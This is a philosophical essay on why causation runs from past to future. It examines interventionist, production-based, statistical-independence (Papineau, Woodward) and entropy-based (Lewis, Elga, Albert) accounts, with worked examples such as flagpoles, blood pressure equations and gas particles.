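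The arrows in a causal graph therefore have a direction, but it need not match the order of events in time. We can draw them from earlier to later variables, but the definition of a structural causal model doesn't require it. Popa (2015), in *Causation as Manipulability and Temporal Direction*, adds that the arrows are part of the modeller's apparatus, so they can't explain why causal relations in the world have a direction.

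Some formal theories treat direction in time as a separate assumption. *A Measure-Theoretic Axiomatisation of Causality* (Park, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2023) starts with the probabilities of everything in a system when nobody interferes. For each group of variables, it then specifies the probabilities that would result from setting those variables. The first axiom says that the probabilities stay the same if no variables are set, and the second says that a variable set to a value takes that value. Neither axiom mentions time, so the paper separately defines a model that *respects time* as one in which no variable has a causal effect on a variable at an earlier time.

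Park and colleagues give the example of a particle that starts at zero and wanders at random (Brownian motion). Suppose we observe that it is back at zero at time 1. This makes it less likely that the particle wandered far earlier, because it would then have been unlikely to return. Its typical distance from zero at time 0.5 is 0.5 with this observation and 0.71 without it. If we instead set the particle to zero at time 1, it jumps there and the probabilities for its earlier path stay the same. This is because they chose a model in which setting the position changes only the later path. A model in which it changes only the earlier path would also satisfy both axioms.

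### Why the four conditions don't settle it

Suppose a coin toss decides in each trial whether to push the body. Without a push, its positions are 0, 2, 4, and with a push they are 0, 3, 5. This seems to prove that the middle position affects the last one and not the first.

But suppose someone believes that causes run backwards here, so that the last position fixes the middle one, which fixes the first. She can say that the push moved the last position to 5, that the middle position followed it to 3, and that the push separately prevented the first position from following to 1. Like Sofia, she can then deny that the push was an intervention. On her account, it violated M1, because the last position was still influencing the middle one, and M2, because the push affected the first position by a route that bypassed the middle one.

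Her story is contrived, since the push has to prevent the change in the first position exactly, every time. Still, M1 to M4 don't rule it out, because we can apply them only after deciding what causes what. Against Woodward, Popa also uses a similar argument that the philosopher J. L. Mackie made in 1965. If we can control A without using B, and B still varies with A, we conclude that A is the cause. But this relies on knowing that our action causes A and isn't an effect of it, so we can use one known causal direction to find others, but not to explain what causal direction is.

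### Putting "earlier" into the definition

Perhaps the direction needs no explanation, because it is part of what we mean by "cause". Hume and Suppes both define a cause as coming before its effect. Price and Weslake explain in *The Time-Asymmetry of Causation* that, on Hume's view, the underlying relation between two events is symmetric, and we call the earlier one the cause. They compare asking why causes come first to asking why the special quality of being royal turns up in ruling families, when "royal" is only our word for such families.

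An interventionist could do the same by adding a fifth condition, that an intervention leaves everything before it as it was. The right answer for the moving body would then be 0, 3, 5 by definition. This solution is simple because it leaves only the direction of time to explain. It also fits almost everything that scientists do. Popa cites psychological evidence that people find it easier to identify causal relations when they can see the cause come first. One drawback is that we could no longer use the direction of causation to explain the direction of time, as some philosophers hope to do.

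Kant describes a ball that makes a dent in the cushion it rests on, with cause and effect occurring at the same time. If causes must be earlier than their effects, the ball can't cause the dent. We could require only that causes be no later than their effects, but then time order wouldn't tell us whether the ball or the dent is the cause.

Popa replies that cause and effect look simultaneous only when we describe them coarsely. For example, Aristotle thought that teaching and learning happen together, but a teacher who presents an argument states the first premise before the student can have learned the argument. The same reply works for the ball, since a cushion takes a moment to spring back when someone lifts the ball. Relativity also supports the reply. Popa cites Luke Glynn's argument that if two events in different places are simultaneous in anyone's frame of reference, an influence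 from one to the other would have to travel faster than light.

This argument doesn't apply when the cause and effect are in the same place, as with a force on a particle and the particle's acceleration. Weaver quotes the philosopher John Earman, who regarded force and acceleration as the paradigm of causation and noted that the usual laws relate them at a single instant. If the force is the cause, it is for some reason other than coming first.

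*Backward causes.* David Lewis objected to ruling out backward causation by definition. He pointed out that careful readers seem able to make sense of time-travel stories, and that physicists have speculated about particles that travel faster than light. He thought we can't dismiss such things without looking at the evidence. So he refused to stipulate in his theory of counterfactuals that the nearest possible worlds share our past, and looked for some feature of our world that would make them share it.

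Max Black tried to show in 1956 that backward causation is impossible, using what philosophers call the *bilking* argument. Suppose a clairvoyant predicts how a coin will land, and the later toss supposedly causes this prediction. Once the prediction is made, anyone can refuse to toss the coin, or use a trick to make it land the other way. The prediction stays the same, so the toss didn't cause it. Michael Dummett replied in 1964 that the argument fails when nobody can interfere with the later event, when the event can't be repeated, or when nobody knows whether the earlier event has happened.

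Popa answers the first of these exceptions with Woodward's theory, which doesn't require that anyone be able to interfere. To rule out backward causation, it is enough that the prediction would have been the same if the toss had gone differently. But a defender of backward causation would deny this, and we can't support it by holding the past fixed, since that is the assumption in dispute. I think the bilking argument works better as a description of an experiment. If people tried to falsify the clairvoyant's predictions and succeeded, that would be strong evidence against backward causation in this case. If they always failed, a definition of "cause" wouldn't explain why.

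Price and Weslake's main objection is that Hume's view doesn't explain why it makes no sense to try to influence the past. Suppose we have a ticket for a lottery that was drawn yesterday, and nobody has announced the result. It would be absurd to try to do something now to make it more likely that our ticket won. On Hume's view, this is because the draw came before anything we do now, so it can't be an effect of what we do. But this only tells us that we wouldn't use the word "effect". If we could do something today that would guarantee that yesterday's draw had gone our way, we would do it, whatever we called the relation.

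Someone who wants the moving body to start at 1 needs to know that setting its middle position to 3 would still leave its first at 0, whatever we call an effect. Price and Weslake conclude that a theory of the direction of causation should help explain why we act for the sake of the future and not the past.

A defender of the definition could say that time order was only meant to explain how we use the word "cause". That seems a fair defence of Suppes, who wanted to distinguish genuine causes from spurious ones, but it doesn't explain why pushes don't change the past.

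### Laws that produce the future

Another way to avoid looking for a further source is to treat the direction as a basic feature of the world. The philosopher Tim Maudlin defended a view of this kind in 2007. As Weaver summarises it, the fundamental laws are laws of change over time that *produce* later states from earlier ones, and nothing more basic can explain this.

On this view, the law of the moving body produces each position from the one before, 2 from 0 and then 4 from 2, rather than only linking the three. If someone moves the body to 3 at the middle moment, the first position already exists, and the law goes on to produce 5 from 3. The mirror-image answer, 1, 3, 4, would require the law to produce an earlier position from a later one. This view also answers the lottery question better than Hume does. Nothing we do now can contribute to yesterday's draw, because the world has already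 produced it.

Maudlin's view doesn't tell us which particular things cause which. Chen and Goldstein (2021), in *Governing Without A Fundamental Direction of Time*, note that his notion of production differs from everyday causality. Everything in an event's past that could have reached it at or below the speed of light helps produce it, so this morning's barometer reading is part of what produces the evening's storm. We would still need interventions to show that the air pressure mattered and the reading didn't. An interventionist might welcome this division, in which the laws supply the direction of time and interventions supply the direction of causation.

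But we can believe that laws govern the world without believing that they produce the future. Chen and Goldstein defend a view on which laws govern by limiting which histories are possible. The law of the moving body would allow the positions 0, 2, 4 and forbid 0, 3, 4, without generating the positions in sequence. Adlam (2022), in *Is There Causation in Fundamental Physics*, argues similarly that fundamental physics can contain more than bare correlations without containing one-way causes. The basic connections could be symmetric, with the difference between cause and effect emerging only at a higher level. So the idea that laws produce the future is justified only if it explains something that symmetric laws can't.

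### Weaver's defence of causation in physics

Weaver argues that causation itself belongs to fundamental physics. He rejects the label "causal primitivism", which he reserves for the view that philosophers can't analyse causation at all. He thinks they can, though not in non-causal terms. His position on direction, however, is similar to Maudlin's, and an earlier book by Weaver has a chapter called "The Brute Asymmetry of Causation".

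Weaver rejects the argument from time-reversal invariance because a process and its reverse can each have a causal direction. When we reverse a film of colliding billiard balls, the ball that was struck becomes the one that strikes, so the reversed film shows a different process with different causes. He is right, but his argument shows only that the laws are compatible with one-way causes.

He also argues that the laws lose their symmetry once we include the effect of a charged body's own field on its motion. But the standard calculation of this effect uses the retarded field, so a direction in time is already built into it.

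Weaver's positive arguments come from experiments. In the 1880s Heinrich Hertz found that a spark across one gap helped a spark cross a second gap nearby. A screen between them, even one made of window glass, weakened the effect. Ultraviolet light from another source also produced it, but visible light didn't. Einstein explained the effect in 1905 by proposing that light arrives in packets of energy, which knock electrons out of metal. Weaver takes this to be a causal process that quantum physics describes.

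He also argues that we know about electrons partly by seeing the droplet tracks they leave in a cloud chamber, a container of vapour that condenses around charged particles. We can see something only if it causes our experience, so electrons must be causes.

These arguments make it hard to deny that physicists discover causes when they study very small things, but they give much less support to the claim that the direction of causation is basic. Hertz changed the light and watched what happened to the sparks afterwards, so he assumed that interventions change what comes later. The droplets in a cloud chamber form by condensation, which Weaver describes as an irreversible process governed by the second law of thermodynamics (the law that entropy tends to rise). Someone who thinks causation gets its direction from entropy could accept everything he says about the tracks.

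### One collision, two readings

Weaver and Rovelli disagree most clearly about collisions. Suppose a stone sliding on frictionless ice at 3 metres per second hits an identical stone at rest. The first stone stops and the second moves off at 3 metres per second. We would normally say that without the collision, the first stone would have kept moving and the second would have stayed still. Rovelli points out that we could equally extend the final velocities backwards and say that the first stone would always have been still and the second always moving. He thinks nothing in the collision favours either description, and that only rising entropy, as when a stone makes waves on a pond, gives us a reason to hold the past fixed.

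Weaver thinks this explanation is backwards. Entropy is a property of large systems, not of a single collision, and it rises in a gas because the molecules collide and change one another's velocities. Once a gas reaches equilibrium, its entropy stops rising, but its molecules still collide. If those collisions are one-way causes, rising entropy can't be what makes them one-way.

That is a difficulty for anyone who accepts both that molecules cause changes in each other's motion and that causation gets its direction from entropy. Rovelli avoids it by denying that such collisions have a direction. We can't settle the matter by observation, because a film of molecules in equilibrium looks just as normal in reverse.

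Weaver's use of simultaneous causes creates a further problem for his side. He replies to Russell's point about two-way dependence by saying that many laws connect a force with an acceleration at the same instant, so they needn't make the future depend on the past. But laws of that kind don't give causation a direction in time either. Suppose a brief force raises a body's velocity by 1 metre per second. If the velocity was 2 metres per second before the force acted, it is 3 afterwards. If it is 2 afterwards, it was 1 before. The force explains the difference between the two velocities in both cases. To conclude that the force changed the later velocity, we still have to hold the earlier one fixed.

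### Could the arrow point the other way?

Price and Weslake object to any view on which the direction of causation is a real feature of the world beyond the physics. If it were, there could be a world with the same physical history as ours but with the causes running backwards. Its inhabitants would have the same records, make the same choices and call the same events causes. We couldn't tell whether we were among them. It also wouldn't matter to us, since we couldn't control yesterday's lottery in either world.

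Weaver could reply that perception is evidence of the direction, because seeing a track requires the track to cause the experience. But people in the reversed world would have the same experiences and believe they saw the same tracks. They would be wrong only about which caused which. Weaver might still say that we are more certain of seeing things than of any sceptical argument. That is a common and reasonable reply to scepticism, but it doesn't explain why the direction matters to what we can do.

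A believer in production can better reply that the direction does make an observable difference. In the trials with the coin, bodies start at 0 whether or not someone pushes them, but the pushed ones end at 5 and the others at 4. The coin toss is therefore independent of where a body starts but correlated with where it ends, as we should expect if the laws produce later states from earlier ones. However, production must then be weighed against other explanations of the same pattern, some of which may not need a basic direction.

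## The view that statistical independence gives causation its direction

Suppose a coin toss decides whether to push a moving body. The toss is independent of where the body starts but correlated with where it ends. Some philosophers think such patterns give causation its direction, so we need not add a direction to the laws of physics. On their view, an effect differs from its causes in that it also varies for reasons unrelated to them.

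### Weight, anxiety and blood pressure

Suppose that weight and anxiety are uncorrelated in some population, but each is correlated with blood pressure. The philosopher David Papineau (2025), in *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, uses this example to show how we can find causes without experiments or information about timing. Weight and anxiety should be correlated if blood pressure influenced both, or if anxiety raised blood pressure and blood pressure raised weight. In the simplest structure that leaves them uncorrelated, weight and anxiety both influence blood pressure.

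This reasoning relies on two principles. The first, which Papineau calls Reichenbach's Principle, is that if two variables are correlated, one causes the other or they have a common cause. The second, the Faithfulness Condition, is that causal links show up as correlations. The reasoning also assumes that the data include every common cause. If social class affected both anxiety and blood pressure, the same correlations could appear even though anxiety had no effect on blood pressure.

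Daniel Hausman generalised the idea in his 1998 book *Causal Asymmetries*. He proposed that the effects of a common cause are causally connected with one another, while the causes of a common effect are independent, and that this difference is what makes causes prior to effects. Papineau turns Hausman's idea into a definition that uses only correlations. A causes B if and only if:

- A is correlated with B;
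- everything correlated with A is correlated with B;
- something correlated with B is not correlated with A.

For example, a sticky needle affects a barometer's reading but is uncorrelated with the air pressure, so the pressure counts as a cause of the reading and not the reverse. The reading doesn't count as a cause of storms, because the sticky needle is correlated with the reading but not with storms.

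The definition assumes that every effect has such an independent source of variation. It also fails when a cause works by two routes that cancel out. The contraceptive pill in the earlier example is uncorrelated with blood clots, so by this definition it isn't a cause of them. Papineau defended theories of this kind in 1992 and 2001 but now rejects them because perfect cancellation, though unlikely, is possible.

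### Laws with independent noise

Papineau now looks for causation in the laws behind the correlations. Suppose we can order some variables, without reference to time, so that a deterministic law fixes the value of each one from variables before it in the list and its own noise term, and all the noise terms are independent of one another. Papineau's thesis is that X causes Y if and only if X is an ancestor of Y in such a system of equations.

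Independence matters because we can rearrange equations. If H (blood pressure) is W + A + e, where W is weight, A is anxiety and e is noise, then it is equally true that

W = H + (−A − e)

A = H + (−W − e)

These equations make blood pressure look like the cause of the other two. But the terms in brackets, which now serve as noise, are correlated because both contain e. Papineau concludes that the original order is the causal one.

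The thesis explains why we can usually infer causes from correlations. If two variables depend on separate sets of independent noise terms, they can't be correlated. So if they are correlated, one must be an ancestor of the other or they must share an ancestor. Papineau counts it as an advantage that the thesis doesn't guarantee Faithfulness, since the pill is an ancestor of clots by two routes whether or not their effects cancel out.

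Correlations without causal links are a harder test. The water level in Venice and the price of bread have both risen since 1800, so they are correlated, although neither affects the other and they need have no common cause. Papineau replies that this is a correlation between two features of years, whereas the relevant laws link each year's price to the previous year's price, and each year's water level to the previous year's level. No law links a year's bread price to its water level, so the correlation is no evidence of a causal link. This seems right. If we treat the price in 1900 and the water level in 1900 as separate variables, they belong to two separate chains with separate noise. They look correlated only because we pool the years. (Papineau also sets aside correlations that arise from selecting cases by a collider, which makes the noise terms dependent, and the correlations between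 entangled particles.)

### Papineau's criticism of interventionism

Woodward defines a cause by the correlation that would remain under an intervention. His account is circular because he defines an intervention partly in terms of the effect's other causes. Papineau asks why Woodward needs to mention causes there. If rich enough correlations can identify those other causes, we could define interventions without using the word "cause", and the account would no longer be circular.

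He also thinks Woodward's theory has trouble with cancelling routes, because an ideal intervention on the pill would leave the number of clots unchanged. Woodward answers by holding pregnancy fixed as well. Michael Strevens, in an exchange with Woodward in 2007 and 2008, argued that Woodward must then always assume that some other interventions don't produce cancelling effects.

Papineau also argues against the idea that our actions show us what causation is. Wealthy parents are more likely to choose expensive schools, so parents' choices are correlated with wealth, which is another cause of exam results, and are not interventions. Woodward can accept this, since his condition M3 already prevents such choices from counting as interventions.

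The strongest part of the criticism is that interventionists use equations with a direction from cause to effect but say little about where that direction comes from. Papineau claims that it comes from independent noise.

### The same data in reverse

We can test this claim on blood pressure. Let W, A and e be independent and normally distributed (following a bell curve), each with mean 0 and variance 1, where variance is a measure of spread. The true law is H = W + A + e, so H has variance 3. Now consider a system that starts with blood pressure:

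H = e₁ (variance 3)

W = H/3 + e₂ (variance 2/3)

A = (H − W)/2 + e₃ (variance 1/2)

The fractions are those that give the best predictions. H is the sum of three equally variable parts, so the best estimate of W is a third of H. Once we also know W, the remainder, H − W, is the sum of two such parts, so the best estimate of A is half the remainder.

In terms of the original quantities, e₂ is (2W − A − e)/3 and e₃ is (A − e)/2. Neither is correlated with H or with the other. Normal variables like these are independent if they are uncorrelated, so the reversed system has independent noise. It also gives the same probabilities for every combination of weight, anxiety and blood pressure. Papineau's rearranged equations had correlated noise only because he solved the original equation for W and A instead of looking for the best predictions.

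The two systems imply different results for interventions. In the reversed system, a drug that lowered blood pressure by 3 units would lower weight and anxiety by 1 unit each, whereas in the original it would change neither. Something must therefore determine which system is correct, and there are several candidates.

Weight and anxiety are uncorrelated in the reversed system only because two contributions to their covariance (a measure of how far they vary together) happen to cancel. Blood pressure, their common cause, contributes +1/2, and the direct effect of weight on anxiety contributes −1/2. If that effect were slightly weaker, weight and anxiety would be correlated. The original system needs no such coincidence, so a researcher should prefer it. But Papineau can't make a rule favouring such systems part of what causation is, because his theory allows cancellations. The rule would give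 the wrong answer in the case of the pill, where the true system needs a cancellation and the one in which pills and clots are independent causes of pregnancy does not.

In *The Statistical Nature of Causation*, Papineau (2022) recognises that when variables are normally distributed, equations in more than one causal order can have independent noise. He replies that only the true system is *expandable*, meaning that we can add any further correlated variable and keep all the noise independent.

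But in the blood pressure example, the reversed system is expandable too. Suppose that half the variance of e is due to salt, S, which is independent of weight and anxiety. We can add the equation

S = (H − W − A)/2 + e₄ (variance 1/4)

and e₄ is independent of all the other noise terms. With normal variables, this always works. We put the new variable last and predict it as well as we can from the others, and the error in that prediction is independent of them.

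The same is true of Papineau's own example. He says that if we start with pills and clots as independent variables and then add pregnancy, the noise terms will no longer all be independent. Suppose that P = −B + u and T = B + P + v, where B is the dose of the pill, P is pregnancy, T is clots, and B, u and v are independent with the same normal distribution. The pill's direct effect on clots and its effect through pregnancy cancel, leaving T = u + v. We can then write P = −B + T/2 + (u − v)/2, where the last term is independent of both B and T, so the noise terms are all still independent.

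Adding variables does help in another way, because the reversed system then requires more coincidences. Salt is uncorrelated with weight and with anxiety, and the reversed system needs two more exact cancellations to reproduce this, while the original needs none. Larger systems therefore give us increasingly strong evidence for the right order. But this evidence depends on Faithfulness, which Papineau regards only as a reliable rule of thumb.

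Suppose instead that the noise isn't normal, and that W, A and e are each +1 or −1 with equal probability. If H is 3, all three must be +1, so W is H/3 and e₂ is 0. If H is 1, e₂ is 2/3 two-thirds of the time and −4/3 otherwise. The noise in the reversed system now depends on H, while the original noise is still independent.

This breaks the tie only if we require noise to be added to the rest of the equation. Papineau's thesis allows any function, so we can make W a function of H and a random number between 0 and 1 that is independent of H. When H is 1, for example, W is +1 if the number is below 2/3 and −1 otherwise. We can do the same for any set of variables in any order. It would also be strange if causation depended on the shape of the noise, since the drug would still do nothing to people's anxiety as the noise came closer to a bell curve.

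Papineau also replies that we can dismiss some unwanted systems because their equations aren't genuine laws, and others because they ignore the difference between macroscopic and microscopic quantities. He leaves the details to his *Causation* (2026), a book-length version of the theory. The reply about microscopic quantities looks the most promising. The noise term e₂ mixes a person's weight, anxiety and everything else, so it is hardly a microscopic detail, whereas e might stand for things like stiff arteries, which doctors can measure separately.

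However, this reply changes the theory. In the reversed equations, e is the mixture, since it equals H − W − A. To say which noise terms are real, we need to know which quantities the world contains and how they arise, and that may already be causal knowledge. Independent noise is excellent evidence of causal direction, but it doesn't seem to be enough to define that direction.

### The flagpole and the gas

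Woodward (2022), in *Flagpoles anyone?*, uses independence for a more modest purpose. He keeps the interventionist definition and asks which features of the world let us infer causal direction without intervening. His main example comes from the philosopher Carl Hempel. A simple law relates the height of a flagpole, the angle of the sun and the length of the shadow, so we can calculate any one of them from the other two. A 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow when the sun is at 45 degrees and a shadow of about 17.3 metres when it is at 30 degrees. We say that the height explains the shadow, although we can just as easily calculate the height from the shadow.

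If we observe poles of various heights at various times of day, height and sun angle are uncorrelated, while the shadow's length is correlated with both, as with weight, anxiety and blood pressure. Woodward assumes that either height and angle determine the shadow, or shadow and angle determine the height. In the second case, the shadow and the angle would have to change together all day in exactly the way that kept the height constant, with the shadow going from 10 metres at 45 degrees to 17.3 metres at 30 degrees, and nothing would explain this coordination.

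The sun's movement changes the shadow independently of the pole's height, so it acts as a soft intervention on the shadow. The height stays the same, which is evidence that shadows don't affect heights. This argument uses no information about time, although light takes a moment to reach the ground.

Another of Woodward's examples bears on Russell's complaint that physical laws contain no causes. The pressure P, volume V and temperature T of a gas obey PV = nRT, where n is the amount of gas and R is a constant. If we seal the gas in a rigid box and surround it with water at a set temperature, the volume and temperature cause the pressure. If we put it in a cylinder with a weight on a movable piston, the weight sets the pressure, and the pressure and temperature cause the volume. The law is the same in both cases, but the causal direction is different. Volume and temperature would be uncorrelated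 across many such boxes, and pressure and temperature would be uncorrelated across many such cylinders. Woodward concludes that the direction depends on the conditions of a particular system as well as on the laws. If he is right, Russell could not have found it by examining the laws alone.

Woodward and Hausman disagree about effects that have only one cause. Hausman holds that there is no fact about the direction of causation if an event lacks two independent causes. Woodward holds that causation has a direction as long as an intervention on the cause would change the effect.

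### When a cause and its link vary separately

Some methods can find a causal direction even with only two variables. They rely on what machine-learning researchers call the principle of independent mechanisms, the idea that what determines how often a cause takes each value is separate from what links the cause to its effect, so one can change without the other.

The barometer illustrates this. In the earlier numbers, the air pressure is low on 30 percent of days, and the barometer reads low on 90 percent of low-pressure days and 10 percent of the others. Suppose a stormier season raises the share of low-pressure days to 50 percent. The barometer works as before, so the 90 and 10 percent stay the same. But the probability that the pressure is low when the reading is low rises from 79 percent to 0.45/0.50, or 90 percent. Only the probabilities of the reading given the pressure are stable,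 which is evidence that the pressure is the cause.

The economist Kevin Hoover used similar reasoning to ask whether the money supply drives prices or the reverse. He looked at whether the relation between them held when the US Federal Reserve changed its policy. If money caused prices, the relation should have stayed stable when the policy changed the money supply. He found that it didn't, and he found evidence that prices influenced money.

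Often nobody has observed such a change, and researchers have only one set of data. They can then look for signs that the supposed cause and its link to the effect are tuned to each other. Suppose that X is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and that Y = X². A tenth of all cases have X below 0.1, so a tenth have Y below 0.01, and the values of Y pile up near 0. If Y were the cause, the link would be X = √Y, which is steepest near 0, where the values of Y are most crowded. X would be evenly spread only if the steepness of the link precisely matched the crowding of Y. It is simpler to suppose that X is the cause.

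This is a fallible guide, because some mechanisms turn uneven inputs into even outputs. For example, a roulette wheel gives each number about the same chance, however unevenly the croupier's spins vary. Woodward replies that the wheel does this for almost any pattern of spins, so it isn't tuned to a particular one. But we can't tell from a single set of data whether the same link would hold for a different input.

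In 2016 Joris Mooij and colleagues tested methods of this kind on 100 pairs of variables whose causal direction was known, such as altitude and temperature. One of the best methods fits an equation with added noise in each direction and chooses the direction in which the noise is independent. It was right about 63 percent of the time, give or take 10 points, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Woodward gives a higher range of 70 to 80 percent for results on many data sets. A version of the tuning method scored about 75 percent on water levels along the Rhine, where levels upstream affect levels downstream.

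These results suggest that the data contain information about causal direction, although 63 percent with that margin is not far above chance. They can't show that causal direction consists in independence. The methods assume that the two variables have no common cause and that the equations have a certain form, and they may fail when either assumption is false. We can tell that a method has failed only if we know the direction in some other way.

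### Could causes lack independence?

Elliott and Lange, in *Running it up the flagpole to see if anyone salutes*, accept that independence is good evidence of causal direction but doubt that it is the source of that direction. They imagine someone blowing up flagpoles during the day so that, by coincidence, the heights of the poles we observe are correlated with the angle of the sun. Height and angle are then no longer independent, but the poles still cause the shadows.

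Elliott and Lange also describe a world with two kinds of particles, p-ons and q-ons. Every ten seconds, a p-on may appear at one place and a q-on at another. The laws make the chances of the two events rise and fall together, although neither event affects the other and they have no common cause. Each particle then deflects others nearby. The particles seem to cause these deflections in the ordinary way, even though the appearances of p-ons and q-ons are correlated. They ask why independence should be the basis of causal direction in our world if direction can exist without it in others.

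Woodward (2022), in *Responses*, resolves the flagpole case by pointing out that independence is a matter of probabilities, not of how often things happen to occur together. Tosses of a fair coin are independent even if ten in a row land heads. If the match between flagpoles and sun angles is a coincidence, heights and angles are still independent. If it isn't a coincidence, we need some other evidence of direction.

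Woodward says of the world of p-ons that our ways of thinking about causes developed in a world where independence is common, so we have no reason to expect them to give reliable verdicts in very different worlds. He adds that we could equally imagine a world in which every change that follows an intervention is a coincidence, and that it would be a mistake to conclude from this that interventions have nothing to do with causation.

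This answer is less satisfying, because the world of p-ons isn't so strange. We can easily say what would happen to a nearby particle if a p-on hadn't appeared, and that seems to be all an interventionist needs. Still, the example is only a small problem for Woodward, who never claimed that causal direction consists in independence. It is a bigger problem for Papineau, who identifies causation with laws that have independent noise. In reply to a similar example, a world in which one hard ball hits another and nothing else exists, he says that we can imagine causation there but that it is impossible. He regards his theory as a discovery about what causation is, not an analysis of the word. But the strength of that reply depends on how well the theory does in our own world, where the reversed systems count against it.

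### Why independence is so common

Weinberger, Williams and Woodward develop Woodward's position in *The Worldly Infrastructure of Causation*. They call independence part of the "worldly infrastructure" that makes causal reasoning possible. They compare it to the fact that light usually comes from above, which the human visual system relies on to work out shapes from shadows. Our judgments of shape would often be wrong without this fact, though it isn't part of what a shape is. Likewise, nobody could run a randomised trial if everything were correlated with everything else, because there would be no coin whose tosses were unrelated to the patients' health.

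They also ask why so many things are independent, and suggest several physical reasons. Forces weaken with distance, so objects that are far apart usually have a negligible influence on one another. Ordinary objects are electrically neutral, which removes most of the electromagnetic force between them. Gravity between everyday objects is tiny compared with the Earth's pull. For example, two planets orbiting far apart around the same star are both influenced mainly by the star, and the small local influences on each are unrelated.

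Independence also depends on how closely we look. The exact positions of the atoms in a coffee cup may be correlated with where its owner is sitting, because of gravity, but the cup's position on the desk is not. Timescale matters too. Farming may affect the climate over a long period, but over five years we can treat rainfall as independent of the crops.

Collisions can remove correlations as well as create them. When two gas molecules collide, their velocities become correlated. As each hits other molecules, the correlation between the two spreads among so many particles that nobody could detect it, and the two are again independent for practical purposes.

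### Why the noise comes first

Neither Papineau's definition nor Woodward's conditions mention time, so explaining why causes come before their effects also requires explaining why independent noise lies in the past of the variables it influences rather than their future.

The physical reasons for independence don't explain causation's direction, because forces weaken with distance in the same way if we reverse the direction of time. Collisions alone don't explain it either. Molecules are usually independent before they collide and correlated just afterwards, but the laws also allow the reverse. The explanation of how collisions hide correlations already assumes that the other molecules are unrelated to the pair beforehand.

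Woodward's example of waves raises the same question. An accelerating charge sends out a spherical wave whose parts are correlated because they have a common cause. The laws also allow a spherical wave to converge on a charge, but this almost never happens, because it would require many independent sources to act in perfect coordination. If we assume that the sources were independent at the start, this explains why converging waves are rare. If we assumed instead that the waves were unrelated at the end, we would expect converging waves to be common and spreading ones rare.

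In his 2022 paper, Papineau suggests an answer from quantum mechanics. A particle can be in a superposition, a combination of several possible states, and measurement gives one definite result, which always comes after the superposition. Papineau proposes that noise terms are the results of many such events, which are independent because they take place in unrelated surroundings. This might explain why the noise comes before the variables it influences. However, he admits that there is more to say, and the proposal relies on a process that already has a direction in time. If superpositions really collapse into one result, that direction comes from the laws rather than from independence. If they only appear to collapse, the usual explanation assumes that the particle and its surroundings were unconnected beforehand, which is again independence in the past.

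The gap is important because, on Papineau's theory, later events would count as the causes of earlier ones in a world where the independent noise lay in the future. To explain why our world isn't like that, we need a reason to treat influences as unrelated before they meet but not afterwards. Statistical mechanics, the theory of how large numbers of particles behave, also treats particles as random at the start of a process but not at its end.

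## The view that the low-entropy past gives causation its direction

A half-melted ice cube in a glass of water was larger five minutes ago and will be smaller in five minutes. Entropy rises in the same direction almost everywhere we look, and many philosophers and physicists think this also explains why interventions change the future but not the past. Their theories borrow much from David Lewis, who tried to explain the same fact without thermodynamics.

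### Small miracles and large ones

In Lewis's theory, whether a counterfactual is true depends on what happens in the possible worlds most similar to ours. Kit Fine objected that this gives the wrong answer for "If Nixon had pressed the launch button, he would have started a nuclear war". A world where the button fails is much more like ours than a world in ruins, so the theory implies that the sentence is false.

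Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, replied with a ranking of what matters for similarity. In order of importance, the most similar worlds:

1. avoid large, widespread violations of our laws of nature;
2. match our world exactly over as much of space and time as possible;
3. avoid small, local violations of our laws;
4. match our world approximately (which counts for little or nothing).

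Nixon could have pressed the button after a "small miracle", such as a few neurons firing differently a moment earlier, and the whole past before that could match ours. *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Causation* (Heitmann, 2024) explains that making the future match too would take a large miracle, which would have to erase Nixon's memory, the current in the wire and the light carrying an image of his hand into space. The nearest worlds where he presses the button therefore share our past but not our future. On this view, the asymmetry exists because events leave many traces afterwards and few beforehand.

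Elga, in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence*, argues that a small miracle is enough to give a world with our future and a different past. Suppose someone cracks an egg into a hot pan at 8:00 and it is cooked by 8:05. If we calculate backwards from the exact state at 8:05, the egg uncooks itself and jumps back into its shell, which requires extraordinary coordination among its molecules. A small miracle that slightly shifted a few molecules would destroy this coordination. Going backwards from 8:05, the egg would then cool and rot, as cooked eggs normally do going forwards. In the usual order of time, a cold, rotten egg would warm up and freshen until 8:05, although nobody had ever cracked it.

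This world matches ours exactly after 8:05. It still contains the broken shell and the cook's memory of breaking it, but both are misleading. Lewis was right that erasing all the traces would take a large miracle, but a small one can make them misleading. His ranking therefore doesn't favour worlds that share our past.

Heitmann adds that Lewis's theory makes almost every ordinary counterfactual false. "If I put this tea in the freezer, it would get colder" requires the tea to cool in *all* the nearest worlds, but any set of such worlds includes a few where the molecules happen to move so that heat flows into the tea. We could ask instead how probable it is that the tea would cool, but probabilities alone would make Elga's problem worse, because in most microstates compatible with a cooked egg, the egg was once rotten and then freshened.

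### Three postulates

In a simple model, a box holds 100 gas particles, 70 of them in the left half, and every second, one randomly chosen particle moves to the other half. The next particle to move has a 70 percent chance of being on the left, so the left half will probably hold 69 particles a second from now. But the last particle to move is also equally likely to be any of the 100. It has a 70 percent chance of being one of the 70 now on the left, in which case the left half held 69 particles a second ago. The reasoning that predicts the particles will become more evenly spread therefore also implies that they were more evenly spread before.

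Physicists call this the reversibility objection. If it applied to everything, our ice cube would probably have been more melted five minutes ago, and fossils would probably have formed from rocks grinding together at random rather than from animals.

Suppose we learn that all 100 particles were on the left 46 seconds ago. The prediction for the next second stays the same, but the chance that the left half held 71 particles a second ago becomes about 70 percent.

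The philosopher David Albert (2000), in *Time and Chance*, does the same for the universe. His theory, which he developed further with Barry Loewer, has three postulates:

- The laws of motion, which work in both directions of time.
- The Past Hypothesis, which says that the universe began in a macrostate of very low entropy.
- A statistical postulate, which makes every microstate compatible with that first macrostate equally probable.

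In principle, this gives a probability for any large-scale event B given any other event A. We take all the possible initial microstates, follow each one forward by the laws, keep the histories in which A happens, and find the share of these in which B happens. Nobody could do this calculation for the real universe, but we can still work out some general features of the result.

Large-scale events branch towards the future much more than towards the past. Microstates in the same macrostate can lead to very different results, as with a coin toss. But the present contains footprints, photographs and fossils, and the Past Hypothesis makes it overwhelmingly probable that most of them are genuine records. Nearly all the histories that fit the present macrostate therefore agree about any past event that left a trace.

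Loewer uses these probabilities to interpret counterfactuals about decisions. If M is the macrostate of the world when someone decides, then the probability that B would happen if they decided on d is P(B | M & d). He assumes that decisions depend on details of the brain too small to show up in M, so M is compatible with each option.

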